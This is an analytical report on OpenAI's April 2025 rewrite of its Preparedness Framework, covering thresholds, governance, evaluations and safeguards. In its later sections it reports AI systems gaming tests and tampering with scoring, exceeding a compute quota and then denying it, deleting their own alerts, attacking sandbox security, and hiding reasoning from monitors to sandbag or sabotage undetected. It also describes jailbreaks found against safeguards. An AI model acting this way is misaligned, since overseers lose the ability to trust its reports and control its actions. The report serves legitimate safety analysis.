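# Why OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and why it did so then

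## The first framework and the reasons given for replacing it

The Preparedness Framework is the policy that OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, uses to test its AI models for capabilities that could cause severe harm and to decide what protections a release needs. Such harms include an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make, and the hacking of military or industrial systems. OpenAI published the first version, a beta, on 18 December 2023. It replaced the beta with version 2 on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released the models o3 and o4-mini.

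Version 2 was still in use well over a year later. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new Californian and European rules, which called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model its highest danger rating under the framework for the first time. By then it had announced another rewrite. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds of a document "most of which dates back to 2023". If that description is right, the April 2025 rewrite kept much of the beta.

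A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. An agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering, such as browsing the web, running code or placing an order, over many steps and with little human direction. A system card is the report of safety tests that OpenAI publishes with a model. The card for o3-mini, for example, covers the company's own safety evaluations, attacks on the model by outside testers, and the tests that the Preparedness Framework requires.

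### How the beta worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) began by saying that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had fallen far short of what was needed. It defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI planned to measure dangerous capabilities early and use the results to decide when it was safe to proceed. On the day of publication, Axios quoted Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, as saying, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). In August 2026, OpenAI described the framework's purpose in more practical terms, as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning how to respond to it.

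The beta covered four areas of risk: cybersecurity; CBRN, which is short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each area a model could score low, medium, high or critical. Low meant, roughly, that the model added little to what people could already do. In shortened form, OpenAI defined the upper levels like this:

| Area | Medium | High | Critical |
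|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers markedly more productive, for example by halving the time that key tasks take | Finds valuable flaws in well-defended targets and shows how to exploit them, without human help; or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software; or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a bare goal |
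| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or lets anyone with basic training create a known one | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole production cycle itself |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
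| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a toy setting | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates in the wild, copies itself out past existing security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI chose these areas as a minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It included deception and social engineering under persuasion, and AI systems doing AI research under autonomy. A rise in any one area was enough to trigger the rules. The company also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers that were not yet on the list. It acknowledged that the thresholds were speculative, which is understandable because it is hard to say what experiment would show that a chatbot had matched a country-wide change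 agent.

OpenAI kept a "scorecard" with two scores for each area. For the pre-mitigation score, testers tried to find the worst the model could do without protections. They gave the raw model prompts tailored to the task, and they also tested copies trained further for the particular misuse. For the post-mitigation score, they ran the same evaluations after adding protections, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI committed to repeating the tests before, during and after training, and whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

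If a model had a pre-mitigation score of high, OpenAI was committed to hardening its security so that nobody could steal the model and remove its protections. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

Near the end of the beta, OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which testers find that a newly trained model scores high for persuasion. The company stops deployment and guards the model against thieves, who in this case would probably be foreign disinformation groups. Staff then add protections until the score falls to medium. If OpenAI can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor checks the result before the company approves the release.

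The beta forbade OpenAI to release a model with a dangerous capability only while the danger still got through the protections. (OpenAI noted that limiting access to trusted parties might count as a protection.) Some press accounts missed this condition. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model that presented more than a "medium risk", and did not mention that the limit applied to the score after mitigation. That omission makes version 2, under which OpenAI may release a highly capable model behind sufficient safeguards, look like the repeal of a ban. Both versions allow such a release, but they differ in how OpenAI must show that the safeguards suffice. Under the beta, the protected model had to score medium or lower when testers ran the evaluations again. Under version 2, OpenAI's staff assess the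 safeguards directly, and its leadership decides whether they are enough.

The old rule remained in force until at least 7 February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) restated it as what "currently" applied in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. In the system card published with o3-mini that winter, OpenAI rated the model medium for CBRN, persuasion and autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium for autonomy, though it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. Because these ratings described o3-mini before mitigation, the model met the deployment rule without added protections, and OpenAI did not need the beta's provisions for bringing a dangerous model back down to medium.

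### Who advised and who decided

Under the beta framework, a Preparedness team ran the tests, kept the scorecard and wrote a monthly report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's leadership and its board of directors. The SAG, a committee with members from across the company, weighed the evidence in each case, and its chair passed the case to the leadership with proposed next steps. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated, made the decision. The board could review decisions and reverse them if necessary.

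The SAG could therefore advise the leadership but not veto its decisions. OpenAI said explicitly that the leadership could decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board.

The SAG predates version 2 of the framework. OpenAI created it in the beta, and according to the o3-mini system card, the SAG recommended that model's rating. Some coverage of version 2 nevertheless gave the impression that the group was new. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published on 15 April 2025 in Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, says that the updated framework "introduces" the SAG. The same article broke the news that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left his post as head of Preparedness some weeks before.

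The slip is understandable, because the group's position had changed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently brought all governance of this work under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had divided the preparedness work among several teams. This fits the appendix on decision-making in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which assigns duties to the SAG, the leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but none to a Preparedness team. The leadership still appoints the SAG, but the line about consulting the board has been removed. The leadership also still makes the final decision, and the sentence about the filibuster is almost unchanged.

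### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI called the beta a living document and expected to update its thresholds often. Under the procedure it set out, anyone who wanted a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it, and the proposal then went through the SAG to the leadership. It is therefore not surprising that OpenAI revised the policy after sixteen months, but that doesn't explain why it made these particular changes or why it made them that week.

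OpenAI kept the basic mechanism in version 2, in which high and critical thresholds trigger responses, as Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* on the day of release. But it dropped the low and medium levels and cut the number of areas that can hold up a release to three, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new one. OpenAI now defines severe harm by its human toll as well as its financial one: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

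OpenAI explained the rewrite in two texts, both dated 15 April 2025. One is the framework itself. In section 1.1, under a heading about why it was updating the policy, the company wrote that its environment was changing in four ways:

- Stronger models will need safeguards that the company has planned in advance. Until then, OpenAI wrote, its models had been safe to deploy because of their own limitations: even without safeguards, the most advanced of them could not pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It now believed itself "on the cusp" of systems that could do new science and act with more independence, and that would soon be capable enough to create such risks. Building safeguards that people can rely on takes more coordination across a company than measuring capabilities does.
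- More frequent releases need tests that scale. Advances in reasoning let OpenAI add capabilities with less training than before, so better models come out more often. The company wanted automated evaluations that could keep pace, and slower periodic checks, or deep dives, to confirm what the automated ones show.
- More laboratories are producing frontier models, the most capable of their time. OpenAI concluded that it had become more important to share its latest thinking and to contribute to common work on safety and security, including work on reasoning models and agents.
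- OpenAI and the wider field have gained experience. The company pointed to a year of research and deployment, to its consultations with outsiders, and to the frameworks of its competitors. In footnotes it acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel a policy of Anthropic's, and that a framework of Meta's had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

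Each item draws a policy conclusion from a factual claim, and either could be wrong. For example, releases may well have sped up, but how much testing a company can safely leave to automated checks would remain an open question. Unlike the other items, the one about other laboratories, as OpenAI worded it, is a reason to publish one's thinking and does not by itself call for a different rule. Section 1.1 is also one-sided by the beta's own standard for proposed changes, since OpenAI gave considerations for the update and none against it.

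The other text, a blog post titled *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), opens with improvements: a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing them, and clearer guidance on how OpenAI evaluates, governs and discloses its safeguards. The post has no separate list of reasons. OpenAI wrote in general terms that it had learned a great deal from its own testing, from outside experts and from the field, and it included the remaining reasons in a list of changes. For instance, that list cites the faster pace of releases to explain a growing suite of automated tests.

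In the framework, OpenAI gave its reasons in section 1.1 and listed the changes separately in a twelve-item log at the back. More frequent releases could lead a company to rewrite its policy, whereas a sharper focus describes the new policy, whatever the reason for writing it. The sharper focus helps explain the rewrite only if the old focus was too wide and OpenAI had come to see this. OpenAI suggested something like this in section 1.1, where it wrote that the past year's work had given it greater clarity on how to prioritize categories of risk. The sharper focus is therefore only as convincing a reason as what OpenAI had in fact learned from that work.

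The same goes for the other two phrases. The case for stronger safeguard requirements rests on OpenAI's forecast that models would soon be capable enough to need safeguards. The case for clearer guidance rests partly on that forecast, because many teams would have to work together on the safeguards, and partly on experience with the beta, whose instructions had presumably been unclear in places.

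Section 1.1 of the framework and the blog post differ in substance on competitors. In section 1.1, OpenAI mentioned the growing number of laboratories and then turned to the importance of sharing. In the blog post, under the heading "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape", it wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included acknowledging the adjustment publicly and keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework also contains this marginal risk clause, but in section 4.3, away from the stated reasons for the rewrite. Someone who read only the blog post could easily conclude that competition was one of those reasons, but little in section 1.1 suggests this.

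## More capable and more agentic models: the case for planning safeguards early

The first reason OpenAI listed in section 1.1 is essentially a forecast about its own models. OpenAI argued that past models were too weak to do severe harm, but that systems capable of it were close. Since reliable safeguards take planning, it concluded that it should plan them before its models needed them.

The premise about planning is the easiest to accept. A small team can measure what a model knows about viruses, but stopping a determined user from getting that knowledge involves the people who train the model, monitor its use, review suspicious accounts and guard against theft. The other two premises are about what models could do, and OpenAI published a good deal of evidence on them before and after the rewrite.

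In version 2, OpenAI acted on this conclusion by committing to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. If a model does cross one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which explains how severe harm could come about, what protects against each route, and how well the protection works. They consider malicious users separately from misaligned models, which cause harm on their own initiative.

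However, OpenAI had already promised in the beta to forecast how risks would develop, to gain lead time on safety and security measures. But the beta lacked a good way to judge safeguards, since testers just reran the capability tests on the protected model. When they did this in February 2025 with deep research, a web-searching agent, the protected version refused the dangerous biology questions and scored zero on the physical steps of making a weapon. Yet outside testers got around some of its refusals on other topics with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. A score of zero shows that a model refuses when someone asks it plainly, but is little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. This is probably the best argument for the new Safeguards Reports, although OpenAI did not make it in section 1.1. In the blog post accompanying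 version 2, OpenAI wrote only that it had focused on reporting capabilities and was now adding detail about safeguards.

### What OpenAI had measured by April 2025

In its *Deep Research System Card*, published on 25 February 2025, seven weeks before the rewrite, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them at high under the beta framework. OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold in the near future and said it was investing more in safeguards and harder tests. It rated deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, medium in all four areas. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium in cybersecurity, and the company began planning tests that more closely resembled real attacks.

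OpenAI had already made the forecast in its February system card, so it probably did not invent it to justify the new framework in April. But the claim became broader between the two documents. In the system card, OpenAI wrote about novices and known biological threats. In section 1.1 of the framework, it used the same phrase, "on the cusp", for systems that can do new science and act more independently. Evidence for the claim about novices does not necessarily support the broader one.

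The system card for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI (2025) published on 16 April, contains the fullest evidence from the time of the rewrite. It was the first card under version 2. The SAG concluded that neither model reached High in any Tracked Category. OpenAI tested the versions it meant to release. It also tested "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer even unsafe requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

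| Test | o3 | o4-mini | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (fixing laboratory procedures) | 43% at best, later revised down | Below 42% | Experts: 42% median, 54% consensus |
| Tacit knowledge in biology | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Experts: 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 59% | 41% | Deep research without browsing: 47% |
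| Cyber-range scenarios solved unaided | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | o1 and o3-mini: 0 of 2 |
| OpenAI pull requests | 44% | 39% | GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini: all below o3 |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | 18% | 24% | o1: 23% |

In biology, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a public dataset, as open-ended questions. Each describes a common laboratory procedure that contains a serious error, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same questions. Only one version of o3, the helpful-only model with web access, beat the median scientist, and none beat the experts' consensus score. Deep research had scored 28% in February.

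The models did better on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, and never published them, so the models could not have looked up the answers. Both o3 and o4-mini outscored a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but not the expert consensus. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, all the models beat the average human score of 40%, but GPT-4o, a much older model, had also done so. The helpful-only versions also scored above 20% on long-form questions about each of five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release.

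OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the added risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. To reach the High threshold, a model has to give meaningful help to novices. In February, OpenAI had said almost the same of deep research and that this met the medium threshold, which no longer existed by April.

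These tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. They don't measure what a novice could do with the model's help, and a beginner could still ruin an experiment even if the model's instructions were as good as an expert's. OpenAI's statement that models were on the cusp was therefore a judgement, reached partly by extrapolating from how quickly scores were rising.

OpenAI tested o3's cybersecurity skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 89% of the high-school-level challenges, 68% of the college-level ones and 59% of the professional-level ones. Because these puzzles have known solutions, OpenAI also built a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. In one scenario, the model starts with access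 to a single machine at a small online shop and has to reach confidential data in cloud storage. The other scenario is simpler and has two machines.

No model solved either scenario on its own or when given a rough plan of attack. o3 and o4-mini succeeded in both only when testers supplied part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, got similar results, with o3 solving 16 of its 19 easy challenges, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The SAG had good grounds for finding that the models fell short of High, although OpenAI did not explain what score would have counted as High.

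Version 2 sets the High threshold for AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI asked the models to reproduce its employees' pull requests (proposed code changes) and counted a success only if the result passed hidden tests. On PaperBench, the models had to replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, including the experiments. o4-mini beat the older o1 by one percentage point, and o3 did worse than o1. OpenAI concluded that the models could handle well-specified coding tasks but did poorly on open-ended ones.

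These results fit fairly well with the premise that past models were too weak to do severe harm. The main caveat, which OpenAI itself noted, is that its evaluations give a lower bound on capability, since someone with better prompts, further training or more time might get more out of the same model. A well-funded attacker may therefore be able to do more with o3 than OpenAI's tests show.

The premise that dangerous systems were close was reasonable in biology but had weaker support in cybersecurity and scientific research. In cybersecurity, the models were improving quickly but could not yet carry out a complete attack. PaperBench, the closest OpenAI came to testing whether models could do new science, measures whether they can replicate research that others have done.

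The evidence that models were becoming more agentic was better. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, ahead of what METR had projected from earlier trends. It also found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts. In one exercise, which asked the model to make a piece of code run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an agent that raised its own computing quota from 100 credits to 500 against instructions and then denied it. Neither organization thought o3 posed a serious risk of catastrophe, but behaviour like this is a reason to plan safeguards against the model itself as well as against its users.

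OpenAI did some of this planning before it had to. Version 2 did not require a Safeguards Report for either model, since neither had reached High, but the company added an automated monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry. Testers had spent about a thousand hours trying to get such answers and had flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of these conversations. OpenAI noted that the simulation did not include attackers who change tactics after being blocked.

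### Whether OpenAI moved the threshold for biology

OpenAI's case for planning early would have meant little if it had made High harder to reach just as its models approached it. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised a similar worry when version 2 came out. She told Goldman and Kahn that it was useful for companies to share how they manage risks, but that she was concerned about moving goalposts. She said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be getting close to it.

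Biology is a good place to test this, because it was where OpenAI thought its models were closest to the line. The two versions compare as follows:

| Threshold | The beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High: novices | Meaningfully improves help so that anyone with basic training in a relevant field can create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | Gives meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that lets anyone with a basic relevant technical background create a known biological or chemical threat |
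| High: experts | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat | No such clause |
| Critical: experts | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat | The same |
| Critical: anyone | Lets anyone at all create a known threat | No such clause |
| Critical: automation | Completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | The same, for biological threats |

The clause about novices, which OpenAI had in mind when it wrote that its models were on the cusp, hardly changed, and if anything became stricter. OpenAI now compares the help a model gives with the help that tools from 2021 gave, so small improvements add up from one model to the next. The beta set no fixed date for comparison, so a company could in principle have compared each model only with the one before and never found a large enough difference.

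Under the beta, a model that let an expert develop even a weak new threat scored high. OpenAI had explained that this would be an early sign of catastrophic new threats, against which vaccines and other defences are weak or do not exist. OpenAI gave up that early warning in version 2, where such a model reaches High only if it also helps novices, and reaches Critical only if the new threat is highly dangerous. Version 2 also lowers the rating from critical to High for a model that lets anyone, even someone without training, create a known threat.

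OpenAI's own tests give no sign that it dropped the expert clause because a model was about to trigger it. Three months after the change, experts from Signature Science, a national security firm, tried to design new biological threats with ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, they found that it summarized published work well but was little more help than existing resources in designing something new, feasible and dangerous. While preparing to release ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also decided to guard against models helping experts with known threats, a risk that its High threshold does not cover.

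Version 2 made part of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Under version 2, it only has to do so in many well-defended critical systems. The strictest rules therefore apply sooner, which is the opposite of what Bogen feared. Her objection is stronger against the removal of persuasion, for which OpenAI had rated deep research Medium only weeks before.

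### Whether the forecast came true

On 18 June 2025, two months after the rewrite, OpenAI repeated its warning about biology. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described the safeguards it was adding. The same day, Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company's executives expected forthcoming models to reach High.

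The first such model came a month later, on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI classed it as a high biological risk, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. The launch came three months after the framework appeared, so the phrase "near future" was fair.

It is less clear whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. It was treating the launch as High as a precaution, because a series of small improvements might together cross the threshold. Fortune (2025) was less careful and explained the rating as meaning that the product can provide such help.

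OpenAI was unsure because the results were mixed. ChatGPT agent scored highest on ProtocolQA but still below the median scientist. OpenAI had also removed more cases in which o3 might have come across the answers online, and o3's score of 43% was below the median too. On the virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that it performed about as well as o3 except on tasks that involve gathering information from many sources, where it answered 4 of 10 questions correctly and o3 had averaged 1.5.

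OpenAI also ran an experiment in which novices with a background in other sciences took hour-long quizzes about producing the poison abrin or anthrax. They took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and another with only search engines and similar resources. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI had designed the experiment to detect a large effect and found none, but it could have missed a smaller one. The participants also used the product with its protections on, so the result is stronger evidence about the safeguards than about the underlying model.

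*Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for applying the High classification without waiting for definitive evidence. That seems like the right policy, but it makes the episode weaker confirmation of the forecast than it appears, because OpenAI both predicted that its models would cross the threshold and decided when to declare that one had, without proof. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way in August 2025, again acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence.

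OpenAI took longer to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. In November 2025, in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, it predicted that models would cross the High threshold in the near future. It first treated a model as High in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February 2026, a little under ten months after the rewrite. OpenAI again called this a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded and, according to Fortune (2026), wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits" high for cybersecurity.

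This time the evidence was stronger. The cyber range had grown to 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 at least once in 16 attempts, including the two that o3 had failed. It also exploited weaknesses in the test that OpenAI had not known about. For example, it found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts it had set off, and retrieved the flag. But the model failed a scenario that involved evading the network's defences, and it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating new releases of its GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

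OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, also for cybersecurity, to a model called Astra on 1 September 2026. The company did not present this rating as a precaution. It reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a single file. Astra had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI had relaxed the relevant clause of the framework in version 2. The results make a good case that Astra can break into many critical systems, but they would not have met the equivalent clause in the beta, which required showing that it could do so across all software.

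Self-improvement is the exception so far. OpenAI ruled out a High rating in this category for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, ten months after writing that systems able to do new science were close. This does not refute the forecast, because a model might well do useful science without matching a mid-career research engineer. The dangers OpenAI foresaw came first in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas it had named as examples in section 1.1.

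### Whether the safeguards were ready

The biology safeguards were in place when OpenAI first needed them. ChatGPT agent launched with a model trained to refuse any help with weapons, a two-stage monitor that checked all of the agent's traffic, and staff who could ban users. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk limits. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven, and had fixed each of the 16 cases or decided that the content was acceptable.

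OpenAI also wrote that these protections built on more than a year of work, so the work must have begun by the summer of 2024, when the beta was in force. This supports OpenAI's claim that reliable safeguards take a long time to prepare. It also means the company could plan them early without a new framework, so the first reason better explains what OpenAI put into version 2 than why it needed a version 2.

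The cybersecurity safeguards were less mature. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers attack its monitor, and in 1,375 hours they found six complete universal jailbreaks. The company decided not to delay the release for these and to fix them later. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI conceded that the monitor still needed hardening, but pointed out that it was only one of several layers of protection.

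OpenAI was furthest behind on safeguards against a misaligned model. The table of thresholds in version 2 calls for these safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it checked internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It also wrote that it had recently noticed an ambiguity in the framework, and that the requirement was meant to apply only if the model could also pursue long tasks without human direction. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for that ability.

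This reading has some basis, because the same table includes long-range autonomy in its description of the risk. But the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. This looks uncomfortably like what Bogen had warned about, because OpenAI narrowed a requirement, or at least announced a narrower reading of it, with the first model to which it would have applied. OpenAI did disclose this, and said it had seen no evidence that the model was inclined to act against its developers.

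OpenAI left planning for Critical models until later. In version 2, it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI had announced another rewrite by the time it classed Astra as Critical, but the two conditions it applied came almost word for word from version 2, which suggests that the update did not arrive in time.

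OpenAI did slow down for Astra, partly because of an accident. AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into another organization's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on protections. OpenAI would not have needed these delays if all its safeguards had been ready, but the delays show that it was willing to wait for safeguards, at least for a few weeks.

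The work seems to have helped. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it was Critical. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organizations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a smaller group of trusted testers.

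One of the safeguards had become less dependable by then. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, but the company said it would need ways to check a model's alignment that do not depend on reading its reasoning.

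## Faster releases: the case for automated testing

If dangerous capabilities were close, OpenAI had to notice when a model reached them. Its second reason for the rewrite was that reasoning training had sped up its releases, so it needed tests quick enough to repeat for each one. OpenAI added in the blog post that it could sometimes improve a model without a major new training run.

OpenAI calls the quick tests scalable evaluations. Each is an automated test of a skill, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure, that stands in for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. The deep dives meant to confirm the results include attacks by human experts, assessments by outside organizations, and experiments in working laboratories.

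### Why reasoning models strained the beta

Under the beta, OpenAI had to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. This trigger suited a company that improved its models mainly through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. A large pre-training run takes months, and engineers know how much computing power it has used, so they can predict a doubling and plan tests for it.

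Reasoning training starts with a model that has already been pre-trained. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds a tenth to the computing power used so far. The total rises by a factor of 1.1, far short of two, even if the model has become much better at planning or writing code. The trigger would require testing only if OpenAI also judged that its new methods used computing power more than 1.8 times as efficiently. But the natural way to estimate that efficiency is to measure how much the model has improved, so OpenAI would have to test the model before it knew whether the trigger applied.

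A reasoning model's abilities also depend on how long OpenAI lets it think. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 and mistakenly shortened its Extended setting too, which it restored on 4 February. Even without further training, such changes affect what users can get from a model, and a longer thinking time could make it more capable overnight.

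GPT-4.5 showed the opposite mismatch. In its system card of 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as its largest model, with pre-training scaled further, but found no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. Two days earlier, deep research had become OpenAI's first model to score medium in cybersecurity. A testing schedule based only on computing power would probably have required new tests for GPT-4.5 and could have missed deep research, which was better at hacking.

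However, besides the doubling rule, OpenAI had promised in the beta to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough, which is a fair description of reasoning training. OpenAI was therefore never free to skip tests of reasoning models. The doubling rule may seem more central than it was because OpenAI's own summary of the beta, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, gives doublings during training runs as its only example of when to test. The strain on the beta came from the amount of work that testing required.

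The beta's sample scorecard illustrates this work with imaginary results, many from experiments with human participants. In one, biology students wrote instructions for making a dangerous agent. Some had only a search engine, while others also had a GPT model. In other experiments, employees received phishing emails written by the model, and a biology laboratory reviewed subtly dangerous research proposals. OpenAI also had to run its tests on several versions of each model. A team might manage all this for one or two big releases a year, but it could hardly do so every few weeks.

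In version 2, OpenAI dropped the doubling rule. It now tests any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards reports don't address. It commits to testing a version during development only if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. This is looser than the beta's promise to test before, during and after training, and it ties the testing schedule more closely to launches.

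### How often OpenAI released models

In the blog post, OpenAI listed six releases for which it had published the results of its preparedness tests. Their launch dates make it possible to check whether releases really had sped up:

| Release | Launch | Days since the one before | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | – | General-purpose model |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 206 | Reasoning model |
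| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 49 | Agent that combines GPT-4o's vision with reasoning training |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 8 | Small reasoning model |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 2 | Agent that runs on an early o3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 25 | General-purpose model with more pre-training |

The average gap is 58 days, but the first gap makes up most of the total. OpenAI launched the last five products within twelve weeks, an average of 21 days apart. The list exaggerates the change a little because it leaves out o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. Including it reduces the longest gap to 122 days, but the later gaps are still much shorter.

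OpenAI was therefore right that releases had sped up. Its explanation also fits every product in that burst except GPT-4.5, since o1, Operator, o3-mini and deep research all came from reasoning training.

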